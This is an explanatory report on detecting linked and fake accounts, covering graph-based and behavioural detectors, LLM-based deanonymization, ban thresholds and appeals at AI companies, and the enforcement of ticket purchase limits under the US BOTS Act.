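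Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the complete friendship network of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million users. They checked about 100 accounts by hand and divided the starting trust among those that passed. These accounts came from all the large communities, so that no honest community would get too little trust. Tuenti's staff then inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all were fake. Random samples suggested that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake too. Among accounts ranked higher than these, the share of fakes soon dropped to about 50% and then to about 10%.

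These results come from fake accounts on a real social network. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported to Tuenti were fake, so the team estimated that staff could find 180,000 fakes in 570 hours using SybilRank's ranking, compared with 10,300 hours using user reports. But Tuenti kept its total number of fake accounts confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share SybilRank missed. The ranking also doesn't show which of the probable fakes belong to the same party.

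Boshmaf (2016) reports that a successor called Íntegro was up to ten times as precise at Tuenti. It predicts which honest users are likely to accept requests from fake accounts, then lets less trust flow through those users.

### The false accounts that didn't cluster

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 false accounts banned by Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. Renren gave the researchers full access to its data. Most of the false accounts (more than 70% in one passage of the paper, 80% in another) were not friends with any other false account. They sent friend requests to popular users, who often accept strangers.

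Most of the false accounts that did have false friends formed one connected group of 63,541. The group had 134,941 ties between false accounts and 9,848,881 ties to honest users, about 73 times as many. It formed by accident. Yang and colleagues looked at the order in which 1,000 of its members had made friends, and found that the ties to other false accounts came at random points. The attackers' software looked for popular accounts to befriend, and some of these were false. A platform that used single linkage on friendships would have attributed all 63,541 accounts to one party.

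Cao and colleagues replied that SybilRank doesn't need false accounts to cluster, only to have few honest friends, and that people could join Tuenti only by invitation, so every false account there had at least one tie. But the accounts in Renren's large group had an average of 155 honest friends each. In SybilRank's own simulations, its accuracy had already dropped a long way when 5,000 false accounts had a total of 1,500 ties to honest accounts, or 0.3 each. It ranked a random honest account above a random false one only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. SybilLimit's guarantee of at most ten false accounts per tie also doesn't usefully limit them if each has 155 ties.

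The results from Tuenti and Renren are compatible, because false accounts could befriend honest users much more easily on Renren. A platform can tell which one it resembles by counting the honest friends of the false accounts it has caught, though the accounts it missed may have more.

On Renren, honest users accepted 26% of friend requests from false accounts, compared with 79% of requests from ordinary users. Renren used this difference, along with how many requests an account sent and how many of its friends knew one another, to find and ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. *Friend or Faux* (2020) applies a similar idea to new Facebook accounts that have sent only a few requests. In tests on Facebook's network, its method, SybilEdge, had an AUC above 0.9, meaning it rated a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one more than 90% of the time.

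### Accounts that act together

SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and their co-authors built at Facebook, ignores friendships and looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time:

1. It records who took each action, when, and either the address it came from or the page, app or person it was aimed at.
2. Two accounts' actions match if they share that address or target and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
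3. The score for a pair is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If one account uploads ten photos from an address, another uploads 12 and eight of them match, the score is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57.
4. SynchroTrap links pairs above a threshold, groups them by single linkage and discards groups of fewer than 200 accounts.

Facebook's security team chose a threshold of 200 accounts because almost all accounts in larger groups turned out to be malicious. The threshold makes chaining less dangerous, but a party with 50 accounts escapes. As a further precaution, Facebook cancelled an account's actions only if they matched actions by every other account in the group.

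In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. When security staff checked random samples from its five uses, between 99% and 100% of the accounts were malicious. In the three uses where Facebook already had other defences, they had missed about 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap found. This is strong evidence from a deployed system, though it doesn't show how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

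The samples also show that accounts under common control may have different owners. About 29% of the accounts caught promoting harmful apps were fake, while attackers had taken over about 64% from real people, through malware or by tricking them. The sample may have been very small, since the published percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth. Even so, a platform that treats each group as one person with many accounts will count some victims as evaders.

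### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network is a model that learns to classify each point in a network from its own features and its neighbours'. It learns from examples which patterns indicate a false account, so it doesn't need a fixed assumption, such as that false accounts have few ties to honest ones. It may therefore do badly when attackers behave in ways the examples didn't include.

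*Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) uses such a network for cars that exchange messages by radio. One attacker can fake a traffic jam by broadcasting under many changing pseudonyms. The system is designed to trace the pseudonyms back to the attacker's vehicle, which is closer to finding linked accounts than spotting fakes is. In four types of attack, it identified 95.45% to 100% of the attackers and falsely accused fewer than 0.2% of normal participants.

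The evaluation didn't use traces from real traffic, which the paper leaves to future work. An online platform also may not reach the same accuracy, because a car has a physical position and speed that the attacker's pseudonyms have to imitate, and an online account has neither. Even with a false positive rate of 0.2%, a platform with a million honest accounts would accuse 2,000 of them.

### Linking writers with language models

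People's posts reveal details such as their job, their city and whether they use capital letters. Matching two accounts on such details used to take an investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues automated this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). A language model summarises what each account's posts reveal about the writer, and a search finds the accounts with the most similar summaries. A model then compares the best candidates and either picks one and rates its confidence in the match, or declines to answer.

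In one test, researchers took users of the discussion site Hacker News who had listed their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details and tried to match the accounts to the profiles. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, a method using language models found 45.1% of the matches, while an older method without them found 0.1%. In a harder test, which matched Reddit users across different film forums, the newer method found 2.8% at the same threshold.

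These benchmark results probably overstate how many evaders the method would find. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their profiles publicly may not have tried to hide. In the Reddit tests, they split one person's posts into two accounts, and the two halves resemble each other more than a main account and a secret one might.

Every account in the main tests had a match, but most accounts on a real platform don't. If the method finds 45.1% of matches and 99% of the matches it reports are correct, it reports a false match for about one account in 220. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 accounts have a second account, and the method errs at the same rate on the rest. It will report about 45 true matches and 46 false ones, so about half of its reported matches will be wrong.

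The same method can expose people who use a second name for good reasons, such as to discuss an illness or criticise an employer. Lermen and colleagues avoided testing it on truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts for ethical reasons. A platform that used it to enforce a quota would apply it to all its users, including pseudonymous ones.

### Agents that vary and agents that look alike

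A language model can give each of 50 accounts its own vocabulary, working hours and route through a website. SynchroTrap considers attackers who spread out their actions in this way. It proves an upper limit on how many accounts can act on the same target without any two matching too closely, even if the attacker has an unlimited supply of accounts. But with the paper's example settings of one-hour windows over a week, the limit is about 2 × 10<sup>49</sup> accounts, so it has no practical effect. The paper also makes a more useful economic argument, that an attacker who spreads actions out needs more time and more addresses, and may miss the customer's deadline. An attacker who uses software agents still faces that deadline, but can more easily give each account its own plausible behavior.

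Varied behaviour also makes classifiers trained on past attacks less reliable. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) makes this objection and instead compares cryptocurrency wallets with a file compressor, which saves space by storing repeated patterns only once. If two wallets' histories take up 1,000 bytes each when compressed separately, they share most of their patterns if they take up 1,100 bytes when compressed together, and few if they take up 1,950. This can reveal a new routine that many accounts share, but not accounts that each have a different routine. Matches need further checking because they don't prove that the same party runs the accounts.

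Agents can also make unrelated customers look like one party. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same agent to check a supplier's prices. The agents run on the developer's cloud servers, connect through the same software, start on the hour and make the same requests in the same order. SynchroTrap works because ordinary people do different things at different times, but here it would score nearly every pair of shops close to 1, which could create about 50 million false links. Comparing the agents' text would help little, because the same model wrote all of it and it may contain no details of anyone's life.

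The scoring method above can handle this if the platform compares each agent with other users of the same product. Every customer of the product has the same connection fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint leaves the odds unchanged. The platform then has to rely on features that differ between customers, such as the payment card, the operator's attestation, the chain of credentials showing who launched the agent, or a private document that appears in two accounts' instructions. If 200 of the 10,000 accounts share a card that nobody else uses, that match is still evidence that the same party runs them.

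To make this comparison, the platform has to know which product each agent is. It can ask agents to declare their software, but an evader could claim to use the most popular product and hide among its customers. A signature from the developer would make the claim harder to fake, but it wouldn't help against an evader who really is a customer and holds 200 accounts with the developer under different names and payment cards.

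## Act on a suspected link and handle mistakes

A platform's response to suspicious accounts should depend on how likely the suspicion is to be correct and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Half the flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of a platform's one million accounts are false, and its detector catches 95% of the false accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 9,500 false accounts and 9,900 honest ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. If only 0.1% of accounts were false, 91% of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

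A second signal greatly improves the result if it is independent of the first. Suppose the platform runs another check, with the same error rates, on the 19,400 flagged accounts.

| Accounts | False | Honest | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by the first check | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Flagged by both checks | 9,025 | 99 | 99% |
| Flagged by the first, cleared by the second | 475 | 9,801 | 5% |

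The second check clears 9,801 honest accounts but also lets 475 false ones go. It helps much less if both checks make the same mistakes. If the second check flags one in five of the honest accounts that the first check flagged, 1,980 honest accounts remain under suspicion, making up 18% of the accounts flagged by both.

### How sure to be before acting

Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to an evader, *B* the benefit of stopping an evader and *C* the cost of doing the same thing to an honest customer. Acting does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

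*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The table assumes that stopping an evader is worth $100. The costs of a mistake are invented, so a platform would have to estimate its own.

| Response | What happens to the account | Cost of a mistake | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quota | All the linked accounts together get one allowance | $5 | 5% |
| Slower service | Each request takes longer | $10 | 9% |
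| Request for verification | The holder must prove who they are | $20 | 17% |
| Delay | Staff look at an order, payout or vote before it takes effect | $50 | 33% |
| Ban | The holder loses the account | $1,900 | 95% |
| Ban on the whole group | Every linked account closes | $1,900 for each honest member | 95% for each member |

With these figures, the platform could ban accounts flagged by both checks. A single flag would justify a delay or a milder measure. The platform should not act against accounts that the second check cleared, because at 4.6% they fall just below the lowest threshold.

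The thresholds rise if a response stops only part of the harm. If slower service prevents a fifth of the harm, *B* is $20 and the platform needs a probability of 33% instead of 9%. An evader can also make up for slower service by adding accounts, unless the platform slows the whole group.

A shared quota is the mildest remedy for evading a cap because it takes away only what the evader gained by using many accounts. A party with 50 accounts, each allowed 100 requests an hour, drops from 5,000 requests an hour to 100 but keeps its accounts and data. If the platform wrongly links two strangers who each make 20 requests an hour, they won't notice, because together they use only 40. The platform can also lift the shared quota immediately.

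A shared quota is less mild when many accounts are wrongly merged. Fifty colleagues who each need 20 requests would have to share 100. The platform could guarantee each account ten requests, but an evader with 50 accounts would then get 500. A shared quota also works badly for some limits. Two honest voters who had to share a vote would each lose half of it, and two strangers who had each paid for an allowance would lose some of what they bought. It also doesn't help against someone who has no right to use the service at all.

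Asking for verification lets honest customers clear themselves, while an evader has to find or rent a person for each account. According to NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data*, Anthropic said the identity checks it introduced on 8 July 2026 would let holders of flagged accounts appeal instead of facing an outright ban. Some honest customers may not respond, because they have no suitable document or don't want to hand over a face scan.

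A delay is most useful before an irreversible action, such as a payout. If a concert sells out in ten minutes, delaying a ticket purchase has the same effect as refusing the sale.

A platform needs evidence about each member before it bans a whole group. Suppose it links 60 accounts and is 99% sure that each of 50 belongs to the group, but only 60% sure about each of the other ten. Its average confidence is 92.5%, but banning the whole group would wrongly ban four or five honest customers, nearly all of them among the ten.

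A correct link between accounts doesn't show that they broke a rule. Pato Molina, chief technology officer of the Argentine financial company Belo, wrote that Anthropic had shut down his whole organisation, which left more than 60 people without Claude. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that the company got its access back and that Molina called the ban an apparent false positive. The accounts did belong to one organisation, so if he is right, the mistake was about what they had done, and banning them together extended it to everyone who used them.

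### The suspensions of October and November 2026

On 1 October 2026, users in Russia and Hong Kong began to report that Anthropic had closed their Claude accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in either place, and these users reached it through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. Some of the Russians paid $200 a month and had connected from the same foreign address for more than a year, according to Inc. Russia (2026) (Инк. in Russian). Their notices cited suspicious signals and offered an appeal.

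Anthropic made no public comment at the time and announced no new policy on VPNs. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026) reports that the *South China Morning Post* inferred from the sudden rise in complaints that the company was deliberately tightening its regional restrictions. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many accounts it closed, and many of the closures may have been correct under its regional rules.

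The complaints of late October are harder to explain. Russians said they had lost access immediately after showing their passports. Some of them lived in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia, where Anthropic offers Claude. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was the cause, and Anthropic's published rules don't list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension. Other users passed the check and kept their accounts, according to Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026). Anthropic checks only some users, often after activity it considers suspicious, so the users it asked for a passport may have been more likely to lose their accounts whatever document they showed.

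Reader surveys can't settle the question, because respondents choose whether to take part, and people who have lost an account have more reason to. This applies to the Russian blogger's poll mentioned earlier, in which 50 of 76 people with Russian documents and 16 of 33 with foreign ones lost access. It also applies to a poll of 297 users of the technology site Habr, cited by Инк., in which 71% of those who connected through their own foreign server had had an account blocked. If only 10% of users had lost access, but they were ten times as likely to respond as the rest, 53% of respondents would report a loss.

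Users of the Chinese forum NodeSeek have suggested that Anthropic gives every new account a hidden score and bans it when the score falls too low. CNews presents this as the forum's hypothesis, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. Many fraud systems use scores, but the users were guessing from their own bans and couldn't see which accounts used in the same way had stayed open.

Similar complaints about OpenAI followed on 7 and 8 November. One subscriber to the $200 ChatGPT Pro plan found his account deactivated without notice and suspected his use of VPN servers in several countries. OpenAI's support staff told him to use the appeal form and gave no reason. Another Pro subscriber learned that OpenAI had closed his account over a suspected link to a previously closed one. He denied ever having another account, and OpenAI rejected his appeal about an hour later, according to ITHome's *曝 ChatGPT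 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃*. His case could be a false merge or a correct link that he denies, and outsiders can't tell which.

OpenAI had not explained the complaints about lost access to ChatGPT accounts or said how many people were affected. Minfin's *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026) reported on 9 November that nothing confirmed a mass campaign or a common cause. If one user's report is accurate, OpenAI acknowledged that at least one earlier ban was a mistake. According to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), the user complained in June and got the account back a week later with an apology, but on the free plan.

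### Notice and appeals

An honest customer can answer an accusation only if they know what it is. A useful notice states the rule, the conduct and the period, and explains how to appeal. For example, a platform might write: "We believe that whoever controls this account also controls one that we closed in May for exceeding its limit." Anthropic's notice to Belo mentioned only a high volume of "signals" that violated Anthropic's usage policy, and Molina wrote that he had no idea which part of the policy his company had broken.

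Platforms have a reason to be vague about why they suspect a link, because an evader who learns that a payment card linked two accounts will use different cards next time. If the link is wrong, the details may also reveal something about another customer. The platform can withhold the details but tell the suspect what would disprove the link, such as proof that two companies have different owners.

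The person who decides the appeal should see the full evidence, including facts the detector didn't use, and be free to overrule the detector. A human check before the ban isn't enough. According to Belo's notice, Anthropic's team had reviewed the signals, yet the company later restored the accounts. One OpenAI user reported that the company rejected a detailed second appeal in about a minute, which makes a careful human reading unlikely.

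Getting better evidence before acting also reduces the staff time needed for fair appeals. If everyone flagged by the first check in the example appealed and each review took 15 minutes, staff would need 4,850 hours. If the platform acted only on accounts flagged by both checks, they would need about 2,280 hours.

A platform can reduce the harm from mistakes while an appeal is pending. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can still log in to export their data, though the violation may limit what they can take. Some OpenAI users complained that they had lost notes and diaries along with their accounts. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold over unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review.

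Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The figures below come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions and cover bans for any reason, not just for linked accounts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
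| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These figures don't measure how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic overturned fewer than 0.4% of its bans in the first half of 2026, but only 3.5% of bans were appealed. Some honest customers give up or open another account, while a party that loses 1,000 throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal. The success rate of appeals more than tripled within six months, either because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it reviewed appeals more generously.

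A successful appeal doesn't prove that the ban was a mistake. Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* describes a user who lost his account after a passport check and got it back about three hours after appealing. He said he was using Claude from Russia, which Anthropic's rules forbid. To estimate how often its bans are wrong, a platform has to review a random sample of them, including uncontested ones.

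### European rules on automatic bans

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, but it must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved and let them ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Slowing a web page probably doesn't have such an effect, but closing an account that a freelance programmer needs for work might.

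The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that host what users post or store to give specific reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms, and to say whether they used automated means. Online platforms, except small firms, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not decide them by automated means alone. These duties apply to restrictions based on information that users provide, so it is less clear how far they cover someone suspended only for having a second account.

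They also don't cover every AI service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. Where the act applies, a notice that mentions only "signals" would probably not meet the duty to give specific reasons.

### Tell whether enforcement works

The number of bans is a poor measure of success. Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. This could be because it caught a larger share of violators, because violators opened more accounts, or because it wrongly banned more honest users. If one party replaces 1,000 banned accounts every week, the platform bans 52,000 accounts a year without stopping that party.

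A more informative measure is how much violators still use the service. In its prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). On revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it keeps receiving payments from violators until it identifies and blocks them. But TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (2026) describes these customers as ones the company later found to be in violation. If so, the estimate leaves out violators the company never caught, and worse detection would lower it.

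A platform can check its enforcement without relying on its own detector by secretly buying 100 accounts from several sellers each month, using them as a customer would and recording how long they last. The staff who run the detector shouldn't know which accounts these are. Thomas and colleagues did something similar with Google accounts, most of which stopped working within a month.

The purchases also help the platform interpret the black-market price. If a $20 account lasts ten days, access costs $2 a day. If enforcement cuts the account's life to four days, access costs $5 a day, even though the advertised price hasn't changed. A higher advertised price doesn't by itself show that enforcement is working, because demand may have risen. The platform can compare the price with that of accounts on a similar service that didn't change its enforcement.

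A platform should also measure how soon a banned party returns. Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian technology company, told Kommersant that one of his employees had lost a Claude account and had simply registered a new one. One anecdote is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why a ban may achieve nothing. The platform can time the return only of people it recognises, so a longer average may mean either that bans deter people or that those who return disguise themselves better.

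Audits of random samples can reveal both kinds of error, but missed evaders are much harder to count. In the example above, the first check leaves 980,600 accounts unflagged, of which 500 are false. A random sample of 2,000 of them should contain about one false account. Staff would find more by sampling the 10,276 accounts that the second check cleared, where a sample of 1,000 should contain about 46. Auditors need their own evidence, because they would otherwise repeat the detector's mistakes. They also shouldn't know which accounts it flagged.

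In doubtful cases, the platform can test a shared quota by applying it to a random half of its weakly linked groups for a month, then comparing the two halves' total use and number of justified complaints. If the groups under the quota respond by opening more accounts, the quota has failed, even if it covered many groups.

Evaders may also move to another company. Inc. Russia reports that many users switched to OpenAI subscriptions after the October bans, although OpenAI doesn't serve Russia either. Their departure is a success if Anthropic only wanted to keep its own capacity for permitted customers, but it changes very little if the aim is to stop certain people from using a capability. Neither company can see the move from its own records.

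## Purchase limits on tickets and sneakers

Artists often price tickets below what some fans would pay, and shoe companies do the same with limited editions. Anyone who buys at the original price can resell for more, so sellers limit each customer to a few tickets or one pair. A reseller can use the markup to pay for extra accounts, payment cards and internet addresses.

### What one concert pays

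In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the concert company Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025), one broker paid about $81,000 for 772 tickets to a Coldplay concert (about $105 each), which resold for more than $170,000 (about $220 each).

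Ticketmaster charges brokers 5% to 8% of the resale price. At 8%, the broker keeps about $75,400 of the difference. If the limit was eight tickets, as it was at two other concerts in the case, the broker needed 97 accounts, and each earned about $777. With a limit of four, the broker would have needed 193 accounts, each earning $391. Both sums are far more than the average 26 cents it cost to verify an account with an American phone number, or the $20 one shop charged for a rented identity check. The calculation leaves out the cost of staff and proxies (services that hide a buyer's internet address), as well as any unsold tickets.

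Not every concert is this profitable. The table uses allegations about two other brokers, Key Investment Group and REPS & Company. The figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's 2026 opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* and from ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits*.

| Concert in 2023 | Broker | Accounts | Tickets | Alleged gain | Gain per account |
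|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | Key Investment Group | 49 | 273 | $119,227 | $2,433 |
| Beyoncé | REPS & Company | About 1,300 | 7,624 | $833,000 | $641 |
| Bruce Springsteen | Key Investment Group | 277 | 1,530 | $20,901 | $75 |

The court calls the Swift and Springsteen sums revenue, but $20,901 is less than $14 a ticket, so both sums are probably what remained after the cost of the tickets. The Springsteen limit was four tickets per account, so 277 accounts could have bought only 1,108 within it. If the figures are right, some individual accounts exceeded the limit.

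REPS allegedly made at least $120.8 million on 18.5 million tickets, or about $6.50 each. An extra cost of $7 a ticket would have eliminated that average profit, but only slightly reduced the $109 it made per Beyoncé ticket. Limits are therefore hardest to enforce at the concerts where fans most need them.

### What the BOTS Act forbids

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to bypass a technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. It is also illegal to resell a ticket obtained that way if the reseller took part in the evasion, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. Like the law against structuring bank deposits, the Act makes the evasion itself an offence.

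The BOTS Act applies to "any person", so someone who gets around a seller's controls by typing in 50 false names by hand is as liable as someone who uses software. The Act protects the controls, so the FTC may have no case if a seller posts a limit but does nothing to enforce it. The Act covers only public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm. Someone who uses ten names to buy ten pairs of limited-edition shoes doesn't break the Act, though they may break the shop's terms.

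The FTC brought its first cases under the BOTS Act in January 2021, against three New York brokers. It alleged that they had used automated software, hidden internet addresses and hundreds of fictitious Ticketmaster accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Files First BOTS Act Cases*. The brokers settled, and the Department of Justice announced civil penalties of $11.2 million, $16 million and $4.4 million, a total of $31.6 million. Because the brokers couldn't pay in full, the FTC required only $3.7 million, or about $25 a ticket.

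### Key Investment Group

In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, alleging that it bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. The judge's summary of the complaint gives a lower figure, more than 107,265 tickets in 14 months. The two figures may count different tickets.

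Ticketmaster checked whether purchases came from verifiable accounts with their own cards and internet addresses, and sometimes texted a code to the buyer's phone. The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group defeated each of these checks. It obtained thousands of card numbers and more than 13,000 accounts, including hundreds bought from strangers. It received the texted codes with SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards at once.

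The company replied that it uses no bots and that the Act therefore doesn't apply to it. It also argued that Ticketmaster knew about its accounts and tolerated them. According to Relix, it further argued that ticket limits apply to individuals and not to companies, and that the FTC's reading would put nearly every Fortune 500 company in breach. Virginia Business reports that the company stated in its own lawsuit against the FTC that its business model makes sense only with multiple accounts.

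This dispute is about the aggregation unit. If the company pays for the tickets and keeps the profit, it is their beneficial owner, no matter which employee buys them. A ticket seller could settle this in advance by posting a limit "per person or company, across all accounts".

On 29 April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case. He held that the Act applies to anyone, whether or not they use bots, and that it doesn't depend on how vigorously a ticket seller enforces its rules. He put off deciding whether Ticketmaster had condoned the purchases. At this stage a judge must assume that the allegations are true, so the FTC still has to prove them. In June a Maryland judge dismissed the company's own lawsuit and told it to raise its constitutional arguments in the FTC's case (Koenig, 2026, *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*).

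Two more cases followed in 2026. Elite Events, a broker in Georgia, allegedly used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert that had a six-ticket limit. According to the FTC, it paid $50 to $270 for each ticket and resold them for $100 to $400. It settled in July without admitting or denying the allegations. AJC's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026) reports that the judgment was about $10.8 million, but Elite has to pay only $300,000 unless it lied about its finances. The $300,000 is less than $3 for each of the more than 100,000 tickets Elite allegedly bought. The settlement also bans its owners from repeating the conduct, which may deter them more than the money. In the second case, the FTC sued REPS in October.

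### A seller that profits from resale

Ticketmaster sells tickets and also runs a marketplace where buyers can resell them. The FTC alleges that when a broker resells a ticket there, Ticketmaster collects fees on the original sale, then 5% to 8% of the resale price from the broker and 17% to 23% from the new buyer. On a ticket that resells for $220, the two resale fees would total $48 to $68. Ticketmaster would earn neither of them if the first buyer went to the concert instead of reselling the ticket.

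Ticketmaster could also tell which accounts belonged together, because brokers used its TradeDesk software to manage their tickets. According to a 2018 presentation, each TradeDesk account was connected to an average of about 200 Ticketmaster accounts. An internal review that year listed five brokers that together had 6,345 accounts and 246,407 concert tickets. They included Key Investment Group, with 3,188 accounts, and REPS, with 1,074. The FTC sued Key Investment Group seven years later and REPS eight years later.

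According to the FTC, Ticketmaster considered or tested several remedies and backed away from all of them.

| Remedy | What Ticketmaster did, according to the FTC |
|---|---|
| Let each large broker list at most eight resale tickets per event | Rejected it in 2018 because of its "serious negative economic impact" |
| Limit purchases from one internet address to four times the ticket limit | Considered it after a review in 2019 but didn't adopt it |
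| Limit each broker to 4, 8 or 16 tickets per concert | Forecast in 2020 that it would lose nearly $220 million a year in resale revenue, and didn't adopt it |
| Group accounts that belong to the same holder | Tested the method, then overruled it to keep tickets flowing to brokers |
| Use an outside company to verify identities | Turned the tool down in 2021 because it was "too effective" |

The last of these is the closest the case comes to a measured result. Brokers complained in online forums that Ticketmaster was blocking their purchases, and an employee wrote that turning the tool down would let the brokers get most of their extra tickets again. This suggests identity checks worked against brokers with false accounts, at least for a while.

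They would work less well against a broker who pays real people. A Ticketmaster engineer compared two men who each end up with 8,000 tickets to resell. One hires 1,000 students to buy eight tickets each, and the other creates 1,000 fake accounts. The engineer pointed out that the company called the first a broker and the second a scalper.

In the most damaging email the FTC quotes, a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who break ticket limits. But the FTC chose which emails to quote, and no court has yet weighed them against the rest of the evidence.

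Ticketmaster denies wrongdoing. It argues that the Act exists to protect ticket sellers from scalpers and that the FTC is punishing the victim (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The company says it has spent more than $1 billion countering scalping since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. These figures are weak evidence against the FTC's allegation, because an employee who logs in to a false account by hand may not be counted as a bot attempt.

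Ticketmaster also warns that liability would discourage purchase limits, because a seller that sets a limit could be liable whenever a broker evades it, while a seller that sets none can't break the Act. This is a fair criticism of how Congress wrote the law. But a seller that resells tickets bought this way is liable only if it was involved in the evasion or knew or should have known about it. A platform could keep its limits and refuse to list tickets that its own records show a broker bought over the limit, though it would lose the resale fees on them.

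On 28 September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the FTC's case, finding it plausible that Ticketmaster had failed to enforce its own policies (Atkins, 2026, *Live Nation Can't Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case*). Live Nation and Ticketmaster filed their answer in October, with 16 defences. In November the FTC argued that the companies can't escape the suit by blaming unnamed scalpers (Bolado, 2026, *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers*). The case is one of several Live Nation will face in 2027 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*).

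### Queues, draws and named tickets

Sellers have also tried to change how they hand out tickets and shoes. The table compares what a party with 1,000 accounts can expect.

| Remedy | What 1,000 accounts get | Drawback for honest buyers |
|---|---|---|
| First-come queue | 1,000 places, near the front if the software is fast | People with slow connections lose out |
| Random queue or draw | 1,000 chances | They can't improve their odds by arriving early |
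| Advance registration | 1,000 chances, minus the accounts the seller catches | They have to sign up before the sale |
| Named ticket, checked at the door | Tickets that are hard to resell | They can't easily pass on a ticket if they fall ill |
| Cap on resale prices | Little profit, if buyers avoid illegal sales | Fewer tickets may be available at the last minute |
| Auction | Little profit, if bids reach the resale price | They pay much more |

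A draw removes the advantage of speed, but a party with more accounts still wins more often. Suppose 99,000 fans enter once each, one party enters 1,000 times, and 10,000 entries win the right to buy tickets. The party can expect 100 wins. It has to pay for ten accounts per win on average, so a win costs ten times as much as an account. If accounts cost 50 cents each, a win costs $5. If each account needs a $20 identity check, a win costs $200, which would still leave a profit on the Coldplay tickets.

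The same check can defeat evasion in a sneaker draw, such as those in Nike's SNKRS app, because the prize is only one pair. If a pair brings a profit of $90 and 2% of entries win, an entry is worth $1.80, so nobody would pay $20 for an account that could enter only once. But an account that can enter 12 draws is worth $21.60, so the shop also has to catch false accounts before they enter many draws.

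Advance registration gives the seller days to look for linked accounts, whereas a popular sale may last only minutes. Ticketmaster used advance registration in 2022 for Taylor Swift's tour, and said that 3.5 million people registered and that it invited about 1.5 million of them. Within days of the sale, it also said that fewer than 5% of the tickets had reached resale sites, but most resales would have happened much later. Key Investment Group allegedly still got 2,280 tickets to 38 Swift concerts, an average of 60 per concert when the limit was six.

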